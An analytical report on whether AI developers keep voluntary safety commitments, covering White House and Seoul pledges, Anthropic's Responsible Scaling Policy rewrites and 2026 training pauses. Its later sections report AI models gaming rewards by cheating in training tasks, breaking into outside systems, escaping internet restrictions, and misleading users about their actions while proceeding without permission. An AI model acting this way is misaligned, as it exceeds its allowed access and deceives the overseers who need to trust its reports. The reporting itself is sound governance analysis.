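In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies.

The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect threats from insiders. For each company and indicator, they searched the company's public documents up to the end of 2024. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations and agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments.

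The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13.3%.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
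| Attack their own models to find dangers (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% or 23% |

Wang and colleagues give both figures for model weights. The figures differ because the software company Palantir has full marks in their results table but appears in their text among eleven companies that scored zero. The top figure, 92%, overstates the industry's performance, because companies that make no audio or image models got those points automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%.

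All sixteen companies described what their models can do, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned credit for red-teaming every kind of risk on the White House's list, or for sharing non-public information with the government.

The study's main limitation is that it counts undisclosed action as no action. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company may guard its model weights well and say little about it, because describing its defences could help a thief.

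The scores can also be too generous, because they are based on what companies wrote about themselves. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The 53% is therefore the share of promises for which companies had published evidence, and the share they kept could be higher or lower. The scores also don't show whether companies acted because of the commitments or would have done the same anyway.

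### The Seoul commitments of 2024

According to the law firm Freshfields, each Seoul signatory agreed to define the level at which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

| Original signatories | Framework by the French summit, 10–11 February 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Naver, OpenAI | Published in 2023 or 2024 |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft | Published in the first ten days of February 2025 |
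| xAI | Draft only |
| IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | No comparable framework |

Nine of the sixteen companies met the deadline. Five of those published in the last few days before it, which suggests that setting a date made a difference.

xAI's draft came with a new deadline, because the company said it would publish a revised version within three months. That date passed in May 2025, and the final framework appeared on 20 August. This is about as clear a broken promise as the record contains, though xAI did deliver in the end.

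Companies have done better at publishing frameworks than at writing strong ones. At Seoul, every signatory promised to halt both development and deployment if necessary, but some of the frameworks in METR's comparison set no conditions for doing so. Most frameworks also got low marks in the 2025 grading.

The promise not to build an intolerably dangerous model is also much harder to check than the promise to publish. The company decides what is intolerable and runs most of the tests, and outsiders may never learn about a model it uses only in-house.

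At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that by late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute pre-release access.

### Late and missing safety reports

Developers usually describe a model's abilities, limits and safety tests in a document called a model card or system card. In the White House commitments, companies agreed to publish such reports for all significant new public releases. The text didn't define "significant" or set a deadline for publishing the report.

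| Model | Release | Safety report | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025, with more detail on 28 April | The release was experimental |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No system card | It wasn't a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | An adviser said that xAI had tested it for dangerous capabilities |

OpenAI's explanation is the best of the three. The commitments covered only models more powerful than any the company already had, and OpenAI already had reasoning models more powerful than GPT-4.1.

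Google's explanation is weaker. It had introduced Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most intelligent model and soon let anyone use it for free, and labeling a model "experimental" doesn't deter people who want to misuse it. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promises. Google replied that it was keeping them and that its models go through rigorous checks, including by the UK's institute.

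xAI never signed the White House commitments, but at Seoul it had promised to be open about how it was carrying out its safety measures. For six weeks the public had only the adviser's word that the tests had taken place.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a report by the day they release a new frontier model. A delay like Google's or xAI's could now lead to a fine.

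### Scorecards in 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, grades leading developers twice a year. For its July 2026 index, seven researchers and governance experts judged nine companies on public information and the companies' survey answers, according to an AFP report in NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The reviewers graded six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety, and gave no company an A in any of them.

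The Korean newspaper article *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (민, 2026) reports that the institute gave Anthropic the best overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. The institute also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping the "red lines" at which they had said they would stop development.

Mistral told AFP that the index doesn't suit its approach of releasing open-weight models. The objection is partly valid, because some safeguards work only for closed models. But Mistral, like Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek, didn't answer the survey, so the experts had less information about these four companies.

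These grades reflect experts' opinions of the quality of a company's safety work, not whether it kept its promises. A company that promised little and kept its promises would still get a poor grade. The institute has also called for a pause in developing the most powerful models, so a company could reasonably suspect it of grading strictly.

### The White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a new set of promises. Amazon and Microsoft, which both have safety frameworks, weren't among the signatories. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a one-page text in which each company agrees to four layers of control:

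- technical controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the findings and has problems fixed.

The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it sets up no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own.

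That choice could matter a great deal because, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*, the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or exclude the most serious risks from the audit. Desai's company sells such assessments and would profit from stricter rules, but readers can confirm these omissions in the accord itself.

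The audit is also narrow. In the text quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended". A company with weak controls would pass if they worked as it designed them.

The original text of the AI accord had no deadlines. The companies agreed to some on 3 December, when they met members of the US administration's AI task force, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

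| Promise | Deadline | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | Yes, if the company names the auditor |
| Form an internal team | 31 December 2026 | Only that it exists |
| Announce a process for internal controls | 31 December 2026 | Yes |
| Have minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | Only if the company publishes them |
| Have a board committee review compliance | 31 January 2027, as an aim | Only if the company discloses the meeting |
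| Fix the problems that auditors find | None | No, because the findings go to the board |

These dates are an improvement. By early 2027 the public should know whether each company has an auditor, but it may not know what the auditor found, because none of the four layers includes publishing the results.

### What happened in the chemical industry

The chemical industry has a much longer record of voluntary promises. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later, the industry's main American trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care and made taking part a condition of membership. Members promised to follow various codes, including ones on preventing pollution and accidents, but for many years the association neither required outside inspections nor punished members that did not comply.

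Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). American factories have to report their toxic releases to the government, so King and Lenox could compare members with non-members from 1987 to 1996, allowing for each factory's size and products. Members did not improve faster, and if anything they improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more than their peers were also more likely to join. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without penalties, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it requires.

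Because joining was voluntary, members may have differed from non-members in ways the data didn't capture. In 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this using data up to 2001, and still found that members' factories released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable factories.

But in a companion study the same two economists found that Responsible Care cut accidents at members' plants by roughly 70%. One possible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on the neighbours. If AI companies behave similarly, they will keep promises about reliability better than promises about weapons knowledge.

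These studies cover years before the mid-2000s, when the association began to require outside certification. They therefore provide little evidence about whether external auditors, the part of the 2026 accord that early Responsible Care lacked, make members keep their promises.

### Did competition cause the failures?

The publication dates show that some companies broke specific promises, and the chemical studies make it plausible that they did so partly because companies that failed faced no consequences. To find out whether pressure from rivals was also a cause, researchers would need to compare companies or periods that differ in how much competition they faced but are otherwise alike.

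In a crude comparison of the White House scores, the companies under more competitive pressure scored higher. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which compete fiercely to build the best models, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. This doesn't show that competition makes companies keep their word, because the six leaders are mostly richer, all belong to an industry body that helps its members meet such commitments, and several signed promises that already suited their business. By contrast, Palantir and Salesforce promised to protect model weights although they mostly build on other companies' models.

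The missed Seoul deadline has several possible explanations too. Mistral and Zhipu are trying to catch up with larger rivals, and the race model predicts that teams that are behind will cut corners. The two companies also have fewer staff to write policies, and may have thought their models too weak to need them. Rost warns of a similar problem in comparing ways of governing AI. The most capable systems are also the most weakly governed, so a handful of cases isn't enough to tell whether the capability or the weak governance causes the trouble.

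Evidence about how a company made a particular decision would be more useful. Duball summarises a New York Times report, based on internal emails, that OpenAI executives pressed for faster model testing and that staff concerns about security went unheeded months before the Hugging Face break-in. The emails are evidence of haste, but executives may hurry to please investors or to start earning revenue, as well as to beat a rival. If safety reports tended to come later when a competitor had just released a strong model, that would be stronger evidence of competitive pressure, but three cases from 2025 are far too few to show whether they do.

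## How have companies rewritten their commitments under competition?

A company can rewrite a safety promise that becomes too expensive to keep, instead of breaking it. Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) since September 2023. In the fifth, version 3.0, it dropped its best-known promise, which was to stop developing a model it couldn't make safe enough.

### The original promise to pause

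Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the 2023 policy as a public promise not to train or deploy models "capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher levels for more capable models. ASL-3, for instance, protects against people with fairly modest resources using a model to help make chemical or biological weapons. If a model was about to need a level that Anthropic hadn't yet put in place, the company would pause.

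*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the promise always had an exception. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if a rival had reached, or was about to reach, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers still took the promise to be binding.

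Anthropic revised the policy three times before version 3.0.

| Version | What became looser | What became stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Full tests every six months instead of three; no fixed safety margin between a model and a threshold; a wider exception for rivals' behaviour | A new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; more internal and outside comment on safety decisions |
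| 2.1 (March 2025) | No promise to define the tests for the next safety level before reaching the current one | A new threshold for helping moderately resourced states develop weapons |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | Nothing |

Some of these changes followed Anthropic's own lapses. Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses from the policy's first year, including a set of tests it finished three days late. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and gave itself more time between tests so that staff wouldn't rush them.

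Version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to reach ASL-3 without deciding how it would test for the level above. Anthropic switched on ASL-3 protections in May 2025 and never fully defined ASL-4. Version 2.2, which took effect earlier that month, relaxed the ASL-3 security standard shortly before the company had to meet it. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the reason: few employees could steal a model, and would-be weapon makers were more likely to get around the safeguards on a public one.

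### What Anthropic will do alone

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry.

| Danger | What Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| A model helps people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
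| A model helps expert teams make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with security that could stop most state-backed thieves |
| A model sabotages work inside an AI company | Report on its models' abilities, its monitoring and the risk | Make a strong argument that the model won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
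| AI automates AI research | Log all critical development work, study its models' behaviour and pursue ambitious security projects | Make a strong argument that no user, insider or AI system will cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic would like regulators or other outside bodies to judge these arguments. Under the old policy, Anthropic had promised to follow some of the items in the right-hand column, but it now writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Williams and Freund point out that the company kept all its existing protections, so the rewrite weakened only its promises about more capable models.

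Anthropic also began to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that it calls "not hard commitments". One goal was to get better at finding jailbreaks than the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that, by the company's own comparison, it met that goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early.

### Risk Reports and outside review

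Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks. In each report, it must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards, explain whether the benefits justify that risk, and disclose where it departed from practices described in the previous report.

Anthropic may decide to go ahead partly because rivals pose similar dangers anyway, which is known as a marginal risk argument. If a terrorist could already get the same help from three other companies' models, releasing a fourth adds little danger. But if all four developers reason this way, none has to fix its model. When Anthropic relies heavily on this argument, it must publish what it knows about its rivals and what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors,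 must then approve the report.

An independent expert has to review a Risk Report only if both of these conditions hold:

- the report covers a "highly capable" model, which could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at no more than five times the cost, or has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress;
- the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge whether they agree with its conclusions.

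The reviewer can't own a stake in Anthropic or have close personal ties to anyone there. Anthropic must show the reviewer nearly everything and ask for public comments within 30 days. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request a review at other times.

Williams and Freund object that Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to leave out. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, defends the narrow rule on external review. He argues that hardly anyone has experience with such reviews and that a careless reviewer could do a lot of damage, because Anthropic couldn't rebut public criticism without revealing secrets. He adds that many potential reviewers are non-profits that might receive donations from Anthropic's employees. He said the company had already begun a voluntary review of its first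 report.

### When Anthropic would still delay a model

Appendix A of the RSP describes three situations in which rivals' behaviour affects what Anthropic must do.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
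| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall safety | Yes, until it does |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

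Suppose Anthropic builds a highly capable model while two rivals are a few months from doing the same. One rival has strong safeguards, and the other is careless or keeps its safeguards secret. Neither of the first two situations applies, so Anthropic doesn't have to delay, even though such a race would be extremely dangerous. In April, Anthropic added to the policy that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but this doesn't oblige it to pause.

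Anthropic has also made its definition of a highly capable model harder to meet. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), AI tools could have counted as doubling the pace of AI progress if they kept it steady when it would otherwise have halved. Since July, progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate Anthropic saw before AI contributed much to the research. The company explained that it wants to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that steady progress might simply continue. Anthropic warned investors in November that it was close to the threshold, so the change could matter soon.

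### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gives three main reasons for the rewrite. First, tests hadn't shown clearly whether its models were dangerous. By 2025 the models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that better models had arrived by the time they finished. Second, the US government had come to care more about competitiveness than about safety rules. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the highest safety levels. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, had judged the strongest level of protection against theft "currently not possible".

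The policy also argues that if one developer paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME in an interview quoted by Futurism that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments… if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

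Karnofsky's main reason is that the promise distorted the company's judgement. If staff had concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, Anthropic would have had to stop or slow its work, perhaps for years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models fell short of the thresholds. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he expects people to assess risks more honestly when a worrying finding doesn't shut the company down.

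### Would a lone pause make the world less safe?

A pause by Anthropic alone backfires if it raises rivals' risks by more than it lowers Anthropic's. Nobody has measured these effects, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that Anthropic and a rival each have a model with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a six-month pause would cut Anthropic's to 1%. If the rival takes the lead and rushes to keep it, its risk might rise to 3.5%, which would raise the combined risk from about 4% to 4.5%. If the rival's risk rose only to 2.5%, the combined risk would fall to 3.5%.

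The effect of a pause depends heavily on the size of Anthropic's lead. With a year's lead, Anthropic could pause for six months and still be in front, which is why Appendix A retains a commitment for that case. Its actual lead is probably much shorter, since Epoch AI estimates that open models are about four months behind closed ones. If a rival is already level with Anthropic, that rival is helping to set the pace now, so a pause would change less. In the race model, a leader also takes more care when nobody is close behind, so the rival might become more careful once Anthropic had dropped back.

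Anthropic's argument assumes that whoever took the lead would be less careful. The Future of Life Institute's July grades put OpenAI and Google DeepMind just below Anthropic, so losing the lead to either might make little difference. Losing it to xAI, which received a failing grade, would be more worrying. The argument also assumes that rivals wouldn't follow Anthropic's example. Karnofsky is confident that some companies close to the frontier would treat a pause as an opportunity, though he doesn't name them.

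Karnofsky and his critics disagree most about how people would interpret a pause. Williams and Freund think it would be a credible sign of danger and could have pushed governments to act. Karnofsky expects that, as long as the evidence is ambiguous, a pause would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and help its rivals recruit and raise money. He compares the situation to a race, in which a proposal to call a draw is most believable when it comes from the leader. Anthropic has warned about AI for years without getting the laws it wants, so giving up billions of dollars might well persuade people who haven't been persuaded by essays. But if no danger became visible during the pause, people might not believe the next warning.

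Karnofsky accepts that it could one day be right for Anthropic to pause alone. He has written down the circumstances in a private document, so outsiders can't hold Anthropic to them.

Anthropic also fears losing its influence over other developers. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) notes that Amodei accepts that a company can set an example from second or joint first place. If so, falling a few months behind wouldn't end Anthropic's influence, and a short pause looks more reasonable.

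### Did the old promise mislead people?

Critics complain that a promise that lapses when it becomes a burden gives false assurance to everyone who relied on it. Some say that Anthropic employees had told them the RSP bound the company, and that people made career decisions because of it. Legislators who believed that developers would stop voluntarily had less reason to pass a law requiring them to. Rivals that wrote similar policies may have expected Anthropic to keep to its own.

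Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause, but says that the company could always revise the policy and that the exception for rivals' behaviour was public. He also says he has seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom.

The dates support the critics. Karnofsky began pressing for the rewrite in February 2025. In May, Anthropic published version 2.2, which still described the RSP as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. That version stayed in force for nine months. Karnofsky wishes the change had come much sooner, and the delay may show only that the company was hard to persuade. Even so, outsiders were relying on a promise that Karnofsky, who was leading work on the policy, wanted to remove.

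His point about distorted judgement supports the new policy better than it supports the old promise. Any promise that makes bad news harmful to a company tempts the company to avoid finding it. An outside judge could reduce that temptation without removing the promise, but Anthropic says no well-established organisation does this kind of work.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first and then warmed to it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they see three options that it had:

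- keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind;
- keep the promise and then use the exception, which would tempt the company to play down the danger;
- drop the promise openly and publish more about the risks.

They prefer the last option, though they worry that other companies will weaken their promises without publishing more. They also think Anthropic should, by its own reasoning, campaign harder for regulation, and that it could have promised a minimum number of safety staff.

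Anthropic could also have promised to delay any model without adequate safeguards for up to three months, whatever its rivals did. On the rough estimate given earlier, a three-month delay would cost between $1.7 billion and $13.6 billion in revenue over a year, if customers who left came back as assumed. The argument against pausing alone is convincing for a pause lasting years, but much weaker for one of up to three months.

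### How other frameworks deal with careless rivals

Anthropic isn't the only developer whose safeguards can depend on what others do.

| Framework | What could loosen the safeguards |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar protections |
| Meta, February 2025 | Other tools already make the same harm possible, because Meta halts development only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe |
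| xAI, August 2025 | xAI judges that a model's benefits outweigh a danger found in testing |

OpenAI's clause sets the most detailed conditions for lowering safeguards in response to a rival. The company must rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must then announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* (2025), OpenAI added the clause in the same month that the Financial Times reported the company had cut safety testing from months to days. The timing is consistent with competitive pressure but doesn't prove that such pressure caused either change.

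Google DeepMind's clause is broader, because it could affect the company's adoption of the whole framework and doesn't require proof that a particular rival was careless. Meta's test already covers rivals' releases, because Meta's model would no longer be unique if another company released one that could help build the same weapon. xAI could release a model with dangerous hacking skills if it thought the model would help defenders more than attackers, whatever its rivals had done.

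### Why it matters whether firms can check each other

A conditional commitment can make a race safer if each firm can see what the other is doing. Suppose firms A and B each promise to be careful as long as the other is. Each earns $10 billion a year if both are careful and $6 billion if both hurry. If only one hurries, it earns $12 billion and the careful firm earns $3 billion.

| | Each firm can check the other | Neither firm can check |
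|---|---|---|
| What B does if A hurries | Notices and hurries too | Doesn't notice and stays careful |
| What A earns by hurrying | $6 billion | $12 billion |
| What A earns if both stay careful | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| A's more profitable choice | Stay careful | Hurry |
| Likely result | Both stay careful | Both hurry and earn $6 billion |

The checks also have to be quick, because A earns the higher profit until B notices. They can't end a race if both firms are already hurrying, because whichever slowed down first would lose money.

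AI companies can't check each other well. Karnofsky says Anthropic finds it very hard to learn about its competitors' safeguards, or about models they are still training or use only in-house. This is one reason he expects Appendix A to do little good or harm. Detailed risk reports from every developer, confirmed by outside experts, would make such promises more useful.

When firms can't check each other's safeguards, the outcome depends on what each firm has to prove. OpenAI's clause keeps its safeguards in place until it confirms that a rival is careless. Under Anthropic's Appendix A, by contrast, Anthropic has to delay in a close race only if it has strong evidence that its rivals are careful. Two evenly matched firms that both used Anthropic's rule would therefore never have to delay. If they both used OpenAI's rule, they would keep their safeguards, although a firm that suspected its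 rival of cheating could still rewrite the rule.

### New promises after the summer of 2026

After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, Anthropic began adding promises about the speed of its research. In a roadmap dated 19 October, it planned to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The company wrote that policies to stop the release of dangerous models might not be enough.

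On 30 November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold back a model when something looks wrong. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future models. The company announced the wait alongside a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Amodei also called for mandatory outside testing and for rules that cover models used only in-house.

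Anthropic took on the 14-day wait unilaterally, nine months after it dropped its open-ended 2023 promise. The wait fits Karnofsky's preference for commitments that a company knows it can keep, since two weeks would use up about an eighth of a four-month lead. It also gives staff time to look for flaws in a model before the model can pass them on to its successors. But the wait ends whether or not staff have found the flaws, whereas the 2023 promise would have held the model back until its safeguards were good enough.

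## When have AI companies slowed down or lost business for safety?

Anthropic and OpenAI spent much of 2026 stopping and restarting their training or holding back models, before Anthropic announced its 14-day wait in November. Neither company has said what these delays cost in dollars.

| What the company held back | For how long | Did a published commitment require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: public release of Claude Mythos | About two months from April | Apparently not |
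| OpenAI: some training of its newest models | Two weeks in the summer; its largest run waited until 28 August | Partly |
| Anthropic: outside cyber tests and higher-risk training | Several weeks in the summer; some training for longer | Apparently not |
| OpenAI: training and in-house use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Arguably |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled; its successor came out on 17 November | Apparently not |

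### Anthropic's limited release of Mythos

Gizmodo reports that in early April, Anthropic said it wouldn't release Mythos to the public because of cybersecurity concerns. Selected organisations could use an early version, Claude Mythos Preview. By June, Anthropic was selling a more heavily safeguarded version, Claude Fable 5, to the public.

Anthropic restricted Mythos because of what the model could do, before any accident involving it became public. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy covered weapons, sabotage and automated research, but not customers who use a model to hack, so it doesn't appear to have required the restriction.

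Anthropic also slowed other work that spring. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. For about a month it froze changes to the tasks it uses in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. Some of the tasks had been rewarding models for cheating. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the tasks and reinstated those only after fixing them.

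If each engineer costs $1 million a year, which is a guess, three months of their time cost less than $40 million. Lost sales of Mythos may have cost far more, but no figures exist. Anthropic's revenue still rose from about $4.6 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, though it might have risen faster without the restriction.

### The summer pauses

On 7 August, OpenAI said it was slowing the release of its next model, Astra. It did so because its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July and because early evidence showed that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading AI company had slowed work on its own model because of its hacking ability before, and quoted a White House official who said OpenAI had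 told the administration voluntarily.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed on 18 August that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The standards include ongoing monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

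The Preparedness Framework required some of this, because its rule on safeguards during development covers Critical models, and OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was one. But the framework doesn't require training to stop for any particular time, and the pause also covered other models. OpenAI later described the pause as carrying out its commitment to slow or stop work that it can't sufficiently safeguard, though the commitment lets OpenAI decide what is sufficient.

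According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large run on 28 August but kept holding back some smaller experiments. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra to customers on 3 September, less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown.

Anthropic first said it didn't need to follow OpenAI. On 14 August it argued that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August it disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks. The two statements aren't strictly contradictory, because Anthropic had stopped only higher-risk reinforcement learning, not all work on a model.

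Anthropic had also stopped outside organisations from testing the hacking abilities of its unreleased models, and briefly stopped its own tests, after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during such tests. By the end of August both kinds of test were running again with stronger containment, and most of the training had resumed. Pausing a safety test reduces a company's sales only if it delays a release, and Anthropic still released a new flagship model, Claude Opus 5.5, in September.

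### OpenAI's second pause and the model it cancelled

On 20 September an OpenAI model in training found a way around its internet restrictions, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. The company used teams of AI agents to search for weaknesses in its defences and fixed the ones they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. If the model was at the Critical level, the Preparedness Framework arguably required OpenAI to stop until its containment was good enough.

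OpenAI now trains its advanced models without live internet access, using a stored copy of part of the web. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would be worth the burden for a company that did it alone. OpenAI was not entirely alone, since Anthropic had begun limiting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI announced its policy, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026).

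OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reported that the model fell short on honesty, among other things. It sometimes misled users about what it had done, and it continued with tasks without asking permission, according to a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the decision part of the normal course of business and said the model wouldn't have been good for users.

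The replacement arrived on 17 November, two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a "High" rating for its ability to speed up AI research, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). It also has a Critical rating for hacking. OpenAI had therefore tightened its safeguards but was also selling a more dangerous kind of model than at the start of the year. The next day, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new safety requirements slow releases.

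### What the delays may have cost OpenAI

Reports differ on OpenAI's revenue. In September, Axios, citing unnamed sources, put the company's run rate near $70 billion. In October, OpenAI reportedly told investors that it was $50 billion. The lower figure is better sourced because it came from OpenAI, which could be sued for overstating its revenue to investors.

The summer pause may have delayed GPT-6 Astra by about two weeks. Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra made customers wait at most seven weeks longer for an upgrade. Nobody has published what share of its revenue OpenAI lost during these delays, so the table uses two guesses.

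| Share of revenue lost during the delay | Two weeks, at $50 billion / $70 billion a year | Seven weeks, at $50 billion / $70 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.10 billion / $0.13 billion | $0.34 billion / $0.47 billion |
| 20% | $0.38 billion / $0.54 billion | $1.3 billion / $1.9 billion |

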